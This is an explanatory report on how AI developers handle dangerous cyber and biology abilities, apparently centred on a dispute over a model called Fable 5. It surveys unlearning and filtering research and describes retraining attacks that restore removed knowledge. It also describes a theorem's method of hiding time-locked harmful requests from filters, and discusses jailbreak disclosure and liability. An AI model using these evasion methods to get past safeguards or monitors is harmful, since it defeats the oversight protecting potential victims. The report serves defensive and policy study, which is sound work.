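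A developer could avoid much of the problem by reporting two figures for each serious bypass. One would compare the bypassed model with what attackers can get today, which officials need to know when deciding whether to withdraw the model. The other would compare it with the tools available in a fixed year, as OpenAI did for biological and chemical weapons. If the first figure stays near zero while the second keeps rising, each release looks harmless next to its rivals even though attackers can do more every year.

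## Whether an ability can be removed from the model itself

Developers need a severity scale for bypasses only because the dangerous ability is still in the model. Researchers have tried to remove such abilities by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, by training a finished model to lose an ability (unlearning), and by confining the ability to parts of the network that they can delete (localisation). Each method works to some degree, but most of the evidence comes from small models and from biology. There is much less evidence for cybersecurity, the field at issue in the Fable 5 dispute.

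### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject from that collection before training, so the model never learns from them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest public tests. The researchers, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To filter the training data, they searched for keywords drawn from papers on dual-use biology. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of these keywords to be flagged. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and let the harmless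 ones back in. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Someone can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that didn't show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no drop in scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

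The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Retraining the filtered models on the same text had no effect on what they knew about biology.

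This is a large improvement on a very low starting point. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing time, because the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. That cost would deter an amateur, but probably not a state weapons programme, which has its own experts.

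Filtering whole documents is also crude, because a long harmless article may contain two dangerous sentences and the filter has to keep or discard all of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to do anything dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

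The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal on biology, but showed no measured loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger models, though the largest one tested had 1.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

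A model ignorant of a subject can still learn to recognise questions it should refuse. After refusal training, the model made with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Unlearning

Filtering only helps before a model is trained, whereas unlearning changes a model that already exists, which takes far less compute than training a new one. In a common method called RMU, researchers show the model dangerous text and adjust its weights until the text produces activations close to a random pattern, while keeping its activations on ordinary text nearly unchanged. If this works, the model's scores on dangerous questions fall towards chance and its other scores stay about the same.

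Unlearning sometimes lowers a model's other scores too. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at predicting the dangerous text, cut the model's score on WMDP-Bio from 83.2% to 25.0%. It also cut the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 82.4% to 28.1%.

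RMU did much better, lowering the biology score to 44.1% without changing the MMLU score. But when the researchers trained the model further on general instructions with the life-science material removed, the biology score rose back to 78.3%. That training can hardly have taught the model so much biology, so most of it must still have been in the weights.

This agrees with results from smaller models. Rathi and Radford found that their largest RMU model regained its medical ability with 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained with token removal, and that the gap grew with model size. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that none of the families of methods it reviewed achieves true forgetting, which it defines as ending up equivalent to a model retrained without the data. Developers that release their weights have more reason to care about this strict standard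 than developers that keep the weights on their own servers, who may not need to meet it.

One possible remedy is to make a model unlearn the ability and then train a second model to imitate the first. The second model copies the first one's behaviour but not its weights, so the suppressed ability is less likely to survive. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), models made this way relearned the ability about as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The experiments covered language and arithmetic tasks. The method requires training a second model, but this takes less compute than a full training run on filtered data.

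### Confining an ability to removable parts

Localisation prepares for removal during training, which adjusts a model's weights after each batch of text. The researchers reserve a small part of the network and let dangerous text adjust only that part. They also train the rest of the network to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. After they deleted the reserved part, restoring the model's knowledge of biology to the normal level took 350 steps of retraining, the same as for a strictly filtered model. For an RMU model, it took only 50. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

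Its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a separate experiment on children's stories in English and Spanish, Spanish stood in for the dangerous subject. The researchers left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once part of the network specialises in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that part too, which is later deleted. With filtering, the model learns from whatever the filter misses.

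*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by another team that included Anthropic researchers, extended the idea to several subjects at once. The team gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run allows 16 combinations. Filtering would need a separate run for each combination. At sizes up to 5 billion parameters, the modular models performed about the same as filtered ones, both on subjects the team kept and on subjects it removed.

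Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and in one respect the removal was modest. When half of the training data had no labels, the modular model still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. For filtering, the figure was 85%. The team suspects that small models predict technical text mainly from their general command of language, which would explain why the gap widened in the larger models. The team's retraining attack was also mild, using about 0.5 million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

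These methods all require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues propose a version called REX for mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. A mixture of experts, a common type of model, contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The team added eight new experts to each layer and trained the router to send dangerous text to them. They then deleted the new experts and used a light round of RMU to remove dangerous knowledge that remained in the model.

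The table gives scores on the WMDP tests for Qwen3.5, before and after further training on general instructions.

| Version | Biology, before | Biology, after | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% | 57.6% | 55.3% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 27.5% | 40.6% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% | 28.2% | 27.3% |

About 80% of REX's original reduction in the biology score remained after the further training, compared with about 13% of RMU's. REX did less well on another model, Intern-S2, where the biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

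The comparison favours REX because the team kept the new experts attached during the further training and deleted them afterwards, so the experts could absorb any dangerous material and be deleted along with it. That suits a developer who wants to improve a model before releasing it. An outsider who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so any retraining would change the parts that remain. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well REX would resist an attacker.

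The loss in harmless performance was somewhat larger than the headline figure. The change of less than 3 points on MMLU in the paper's summary is the difference between the model with its new experts and the same model without them. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, the biology version lost 5.2 points. Across the three models tested, biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but 57% to 75% of the loss, so students and doctors would notice it more than most users.

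### Biological facts and programming skill

Removal seems to work best on precise knowledge that few documents contain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering worked for dangerous biology but had given mixed results in earlier attempts to make models less toxic. A model can pick up rudeness from almost any source, but it can't easily work out the result of a particular virology experiment without having read about it.

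Much of hacking is closer to a general skill. In the earlier example of a program that never checks the length of a name, a model that understands how programs use memory can predict what a longer name would do, even if its training data contained nothing about hacking. Leaving out security writing would remove the jargon and the well-known tricks, but not the ability to follow what a program does with unexpected input. To remove that ability, a developer would have to make the model worse at programming, much as Moussouris argued.

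Some dangerous abilities are easier to remove than others. An attacker who wants to sabotage a power station needs specialised facts about its control systems, and a filter could remove many of those. Laboratory work depends more on general skills, such as planning experiments and working out why one failed. A sufficiently capable model might also infer some of the missing biology from the knowledge it retains.

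Some experiments suggest that cybersecurity knowledge is hard to remove without damaging a model's other abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), unlearning with one collection of cybersecurity texts caused a large drop in a model's general ability. The choice of texts may have caused the drop, though, since texts that the researchers generated worked about as well as ones chosen by experts. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025), existing methods for making a model forget particular programs also damage its basic ability to program.

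This makes success hard to recognise. *UNBIND* (2026) points out that a model may stop reproducing a piece of code because it has forgotten that code or because it has become worse at programming. The paper's method largely avoids this damage, with the model solving at most eight fewer problems across two programming tests. But the method steers the model as it runs and doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the steering.

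Other results suggest that separation is possible. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a large fall in scores on offensive cybersecurity questions with minimal effect on general computing knowledge. REX brought Qwen3.5 close to chance on cybersecurity with a loss of 1.7 points on MMLU, which appears smaller than the loss from removing biology. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes reducing a model's score on a programming test to zero while preserving its ability in maths. Even a skill as broad as programming can apparently be suppressed, but doing so also makes the model useless for cyber defence.

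The favourable results mostly concern what models know about security. WMDP's cybersecurity section is a multiple-choice test, and Roland and colleagues built their cybersecurity module from research papers. Jin and colleagues tested general knowledge, reasoning and school maths, but report no programming test. A model could fail every question about attack techniques and still be able to find a flaw in a file. It could also do well on MMLU despite having become worse at repairing flaws. A third model, Gemma 4, showed a hint of wider damage. Its maths score fell from 71.4% to 53.6% when the team removed cybersecurity, though further training restored most of the loss.

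Nobody appears to have removed the ability to write exploits from a strong model and then checked that it could still find and repair flaws, which is the separation Fable 5 would need. The case for removal is considerably better for specialised biology, although those experiments also used stand-ins for the dangerous material.

### Missing facts and lost uses

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the right abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of their defences worked when the researchers combined the abstracts with retraining.

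The researchers note that a person who can give a model the right document could also read it, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less so when a model searches hundreds of papers, picks out the relevant ones and combines them into a plan, since that saves an attacker time and expertise. In cybersecurity, manuals and descriptions of known attacks are easy to find, so a model with strong programming skills and a search tool could probably replace much of what a filter had removed.

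A developer can use the same weakness to give vetted scientists the ability, by supplying them with a database of the missing material. Modules allow this more directly, because the developer can leave the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory. But a full version then has to exist, and if someone steals it or gets through the vetting, the removal gives no protection. The developer still gains a public version whose users can't reach the ability by getting past a classifier.

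Without such a second version, vaccine developers and defenders lose the ability too. A developer that filters training data also has to decide what is too dangerous before it knows what the model will be able to do, and its mistakes take much longer to correct than mistakes in a classifier. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of the launch. If it had filtered the same material out of the training data, biologists might have had to wait for the next model.

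### A theorem about filters outside the model

If removal is incomplete, developers will go on relying on classifiers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no outside filter of a certain kind can catch every harmful request. The result rests on several assumptions:

- Some prompts make the model produce harmful output.
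- Harmless prompts vary a great deal, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't see the model's internals while in use.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to set but take a long, predictable amount of computing to solve.

One well-known puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The answer is

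r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two primes. Anyone who knows the primes has a shortcut. Take n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Without the shortcut, the solver has to do ten squarings, which give 16. Whoever set the puzzle can instead work out (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes, nobody knows a fast way to recover them from n. The squarings also have to be done in order, so extra computers don't help.

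In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the answer to such a puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, read the request and carry it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one. A filter as powerful as the model would avoid this problem, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted model, and who would make sure that the filter was safe.

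The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that Fable 5 or any other product is one. The researchers designed their model to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and they admit that this behaviour may be contrived. Typical attackers use prompts that a good classifier has some chance of recognising. The theorem doesn't estimate how often classifiers fail, and it doesn't rule out a classifier that stops nearly every real attack. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that was regarded as a theoretical edge case until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it doesn't show that this weakness will matter.

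A similar proof covers filters that check the model's answers, even filters that run for longer than the model. It applies only when the harm in an answer is hard to work out. That condition fits a complicated business plan with a hidden purpose better than ransomware, which an expert can usually identify.

Fable 5's safeguards also fall partly outside the theorem. The cyber probe reads the model's activations, so it might detect traces of a hidden request that the model had decoded. Anthropic monitors patterns across many conversations, whereas the proof covers one prompt at a time. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, and that developers can't achieve safety with external filters alone. The mathematics supports this if "safety" means a guarantee that covers every possible model. It is much weaker evidence on whether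 a particular set of classifiers, backed by monitoring and repair, makes a particular model safe enough to release.

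## Who is responsible for the remaining risk

Safeguards don't stop every attacker, and nobody appears to have removed the ability to write exploits from a strong model without harming defenders. Releasing a model like Fable 5 therefore leaves some risk. People disagree about who should be responsible for that risk, and each answer implies a different remedy.

| Where the responsibility lies | Reason | Remedy |
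|---|---|---|
| The developer's decision to release | The developer knew what the model could do | Withholding, recall or liability for damage |
| The design of the safeguards | A better design would have blocked the request | Repair and disclosure |
| The ability itself | Any provider that offers it creates the same risk | Control of access across all providers |
| The person who misuses the model | That person intended the harm | Prosecution, lawsuits and account bans |
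| The person who publishes a bypass | Others could not have used it otherwise | Private reporting and a delay before publication |

Several of these answers can be right about the same incident. How much each one matters depends on what the attacker got from the model and how they got it.

### A clinic, a hospital and a harmless question

Suppose a thief uses a narrow bypass to make Fable 5 review the code of a clinic's booking system. The model finds a flaw that free scanners also find, and the thief exploits it to steal patient records. The thief is plainly responsible. Withdrawing Fable 5 would not have protected the clinic, because the thief could have used a scanner or a downloaded copy of Kimi. Controlling access to the ability would also mean restricting the scanners, which defenders need.

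Anthropic could repair the bypass, but the benefit would be small and the repair would make the model somewhat less useful to honest users, as happened when the classifier added after Amazon's report blocked more routine coding. Whoever published the bypass contributed little, since the thief had other ways in. CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the severity of a bypass, and the clinic's case belongs at the low end of its range, where the response is simply to patch the bypass.

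Suppose a criminal group finds a universal bypass. The group uses it to make Fable 5 write exploits for unknown flaws in hospital software, which no other available model can do, and shuts down several hospitals. The decision to release matters a great deal here, because the attack would not have happened without it. Anthropic also knew how capable the model was and had written that someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually. A recall is reasonable, at least until a repair works. CNAS's stronger responses include limiting access to users with a verified identity, cutting off public access, and helping likely targets protect their systems.

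Officials can control access in the hospital case too, but only for a while. While only one company has the ability, they have one provider to deal with. Once an open-weight model has it, they can't recall the copies. Prosecution is less useful than in the clinic's case, because a group capable of this may work from a country that won't extradite its members. If the group took the bypass from a public post, the person who posted it shares the blame.

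A third attacker asks Fable 5 about a historical vulnerability and gets help with administering a network, then writes the exploit himself. Both requests are on Anthropic's list of benign uses, although the company notes that attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports. Because he doesn't bypass any safeguard, there is no bypass to repair, rate or publish. If anyone besides the attacker is at fault, it is Anthropic, for drawing the line between allowed and blocked requests in the wrong place. Moving that line would take the same help away from every network administrator.

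Monitoring might reveal a pattern across a user's requests, but only if the user does enough of the work through the model. Anthropic's cyber classifiers also leave out some harms, such as fraud without malware, though separate classifiers cover some of these.

Businesses that build on a model also have some responsibility. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises them to assume someone could manipulate the model, to restrict what it can do in their systems, and to require a person to approve sensitive actions. These precautions limit the damage whether the attacker used a bypass or an ordinary request. They do not protect the hospitals, which were not Anthropic's customers.

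### Reporting and publishing a bypass

A developer can repair a bypass only if it knows about it, so how it treats the people who find one matters a great deal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that most developers treat them badly. People who look for harmful answers break the companies' usage policies, and the promises not to sue that protect security researchers may not cover them, because companies often exclude bypasses from their ordinary security programmes. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he knows the reporting channels well but also has an interest in more outside testing.

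Researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a bypass. To report one related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the finding by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even bypasses the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds a bypass that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others.

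Researchers who report problems to other developers can get a worse response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal bypass. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report a bypass without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding once they agree the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open here than on weapons because the government had just forced Fable 5 offline.

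A researcher who posts a working universal bypass without warning anyone is partly responsible for what others do with it. Someone who reports it, waits for a repair, and then describes the weakness in general terms is much less responsible. The case is harder when the developer ignores the report, because publishing may be the only way to force a repair but also gives attackers the technique in the meantime.

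A neutral organisation would make that choice rarer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose one modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which since 1988 has taken reports of software flaws, arranged fixes with the affected companies, and limited how long a flaw stays secret. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process. The tool works only if developers choose to cooperate.

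Some developers may have a legal reason not to acknowledge reports of danger. Acknowledging a report creates a record that the company knew about the danger, which an injured person could later use in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of this encourages companies to ignore reports. If they are right, the threat of liability could slow repairs, unless courts also treat ignoring a credible report as careless.

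### What a court would have to decide

No court appears to have ruled on harm caused with a model whose safeguards were bypassed, so lawyers have to reason from other cases. In a US negligence claim, the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

Reasonable care depends partly on foreseeability, which is whether a sensible developer would have expected this kind of harm. A company can be liable for misuse it should have expected, even if its terms of service forbid that misuse. Rane (2026) points out that lawyers use the same concept in criminal, contract and administrative law, so a ruling on what AI developers can foresee could affect areas of law well beyond negligence. Anthropic would struggle to argue that bypasses of Fable 5 were unforeseeable, since it predicted them at launch.

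Foreseeing a danger doesn't make the release careless, though. Some judges compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. By this reasoning, leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month of extra testing costs $30 million and reduces the chance of a $2 billion attack by 1 percentage point. The testing prevents an expected loss of $20 million, so skipping it isn't careless. If it reduces the chance by 3 points, the expected saving is $60 million and skipping it is careless. Nobody can estimate P well for a bypass that no one has found yet, so expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than this.

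A design defect claim concerns the product itself, and in many US states the injured person has to show that a feasible safer design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The minimum standard that FAR.AI proposed in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* could help them show this, because a developer would struggle to call defences impractical when its rivals already use them. The standard would be much less useful against Anthropic, whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's tests.

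Product Law Perspective (2025) asks how design-defect claims will work when the design keeps changing. Anthropic changes its classifiers often, so a court would have to establish how they worked on the day of the attack. US federal courts generally wouldn't let a claimant use Anthropic's later repairs to prove that the earlier design was defective.

It is also unsettled whether an AI model is a product. This matters because sellers of defective products can face strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, cites a California case in which Amazon was strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery because Amazon was an integral part of the chain that delivered the battery. Cases like this concern physical goods, not software. Lawfare argues that courts should treat AI as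 a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. That argument applies much better to the attack on the hospitals than to the theft from the clinic.

Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, discusses a different form of strict liability, which covers abnormally dangerous activities. The classic example is blasting with explosives. If a court put the release of a Mythos-class model in that category, Anthropic would have to pay for the damage to the hospitals however good its safeguards were. But a developer that has to pay for all the harm, while other people get much of the benefit, may withhold models that would do more good than harm.

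In all three examples, a criminal acts between the release and the harm. Lawyers call such an act a superseding cause if it frees an earlier careless party from liability. Deliberate crimes often do, except when the crime is the danger that the earlier party should have guarded against. Anthropic built Fable 5's safeguards largely to stop criminals, so if it had built them carelessly, it couldn't easily blame a criminal who got past them. Even so, courts sometimes refuse to hold a company liable for a crime that it foreseeably enabled. US states have disagreed about this in gun cases and could disagree about AI models too.

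Anthropic would again argue that other models can do the same things, this time to dispute causation. The Minnesota article cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, in which California's Supreme Court held that the test is whether the defendant was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. Anthropic would argue that the thief could have robbed the clinic with a free scanner, and the clinic would reply that he actually used Fable 5. It is unclear which side would win. Anthropic would not have this defence in the hospitals' case, because no other available model could have written the exploits.

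The victim of an attack that used permitted requests would have an even harder case. *Product Liability and Safety* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes how people suing AI companies argue that the company's design choices caused the harm, not misuse. Those arguments concern users who trusted a chatbot's advice, but someone harmed by the third attacker could similarly argue that Anthropic chose to answer the attacker's questions. However, the questions looked harmless and the answers help many defenders, so a jury might well find the choice reasonable.

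Criminal law applies more clearly to the attacker than to anyone else, because breaking into computers is illegal with or without an AI model. Just Security calls the issues novel and says it is uncertain how prosecutors and courts will respond. A developer that neither intended nor knew of a crime would be hard to convict, because criminal laws usually require some guilty state of mind.

### What existing rules regulate

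Regulators can act before anyone has been harmed, but the rules they have made regulate different things.

| Rule | What the duties attach to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export order of 12 June | Two named models | Lifted on 30 June, but the Commerce Department can reimpose it |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | How the provider assesses and handles risk | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | The developer's published safety procedures and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
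| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's safety procedures and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Because the export order applied to the models themselves, Anthropic needed a licence however good its testing and monitoring were. The order did not cover other developers' models, even if they had weaker safeguards. Its narrow scope made it quick to impose and, in principle, suited to an emergency like the attack on the hospitals, but it was a poor way to deal with an ability that many models share.

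The EU's rules govern the provider's conduct over time. METR, a research nonprofit, has written an example safety framework that a company might adopt under the Code of Practice. In a November version (METR, 2025), the imaginary developer promises to assess risks that could "reasonably foreseeably" cause large-scale harm in four areas, including cyber offence. It also promises to decide when a risk is unacceptable, add suitable safeguards, and remain accountable throughout the model's life. METR warns that its example may not follow the Code in every respect.

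Under rules like these, a provider that tested its safeguards thoroughly and responded quickly could comply even if a serious attack bypassed them. A careless provider could break the rules without ever being attacked. Judging providers by their conduct makes sense if no safeguard can be perfect. But a provider could follow its procedures and still release a model that is too dangerous, so a regulator has to judge whether the procedures are good enough as well as whether the provider followed them.

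State lawmakers in the United States have also concentrated on procedures. In its report on FAR.AI's tests, WIRED noted that California and New York had recently passed laws on the subject. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those incidents mostly involve actual harm or a loss of control over the model, so a developer probably wouldn't have to report a bypass that Amazon's researchers had found but nobody had used.

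California's law also includes a baseline, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could therefore point to a textbook with the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. This avoids part of the problem with marginal risk, because a company can't use a rival's weak safeguards to excuse its own.

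New York's law takes effect a few weeks from now, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Such rules are easier to enforce if outsiders audit the developer. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised and kept honest records, but can't guarantee that nobody will later find a universal bypass.

Illinois lawmakers have considered a bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 and withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Such a limit would weaken liability in the cases where the developer's responsibility is greatest, such as the attack on the hospitals.

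### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made four commitments to the US government when Fable 5 returned. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them, so the company can't treat all of them as purely voluntary.

The first is early access for government testers, which Anthropic limits to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It builds on the voluntary review system that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June, which lets developers offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days. Earlier access alone would not necessarily have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, because Anthropic had already involved the government in testing it. But if early access had worked well before June, officials might have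 settled their doubts before the public could use the model.

Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse. It will share its reports on attackers before publishing them and take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. These commitments matter most in a case like the hospitals', where officials could warn likely targets while Anthropic worked on a repair, but they don't guarantee that customers or other developers will hear about a bypass in time.

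Anthropic said it would support joint research by setting up dedicated teams and providing computing power for the government's own tests, but it gave no figure for either. With their own computing budget, government testers could run the model comparisons that only Anthropic has published so far, though they would still depend on the company for some of what they need to check its claims.

The last commitment is to work towards a common, voluntary industry standard for security and testing. It has the most visible follow-through, in Anthropic's draft severity scale and the Frontier Model Forum's November framework. The Forum's four factors, which Kumari lists as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, closely match Anthropic's.

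A rating doesn't determine how fast a company should repair a bypass or when it should withdraw a model. Bove reported in July that Anthropic also wanted a shared playbook for responses, but it is unclear how much progress the industry has made on one. The public record also doesn't show how much early testing or joint research has taken place since. The HackerOne programme is the best-documented change, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave have independently described its terms and compared them with those of other companies.

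### The demand for a statute

Anthropic wrote in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When Fable 5 returned, the company asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules would suit Anthropic, which already spends heavily on safeguards, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

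Senator Mark Warner wants Congress to create a framework for testing and approving frontier models, based on transparency, predictability and fairness, CyberScoop reports. He may be asking for more than Anthropic is, because developers would have to wait for approval rather than being free to release a model unless officials blocked it. Warner also suggested that the order might reflect the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A statute with clear criteria would make that suspicion easier to test, because officials would have to give reasons that a court could review.

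A useful statute would have to treat a bypass like the clinic's differently from one like the hospitals'. The government ratings that CNAS proposes could make that distinction. Congress could tie stronger powers to higher ratings, so that officials could order a short withdrawal for a severe bypass but only a repair for a mild one. CNAS also wants officials to meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The rating system would still not cover harm through permitted requests, since there would be no bypass to rate.

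US law also has limited reach. Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters (via iTnews) that there now seemed to be a process for American models, but that it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. Congress could at most restrict companies that host such models in the United States.

Congress does not appear to have passed such a statute by December 2026. The government can still ask developers to hold models back, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, or use export controls again. Neither requires the government to show publicly that bypassing a model's safeguards gives attackers anything new.
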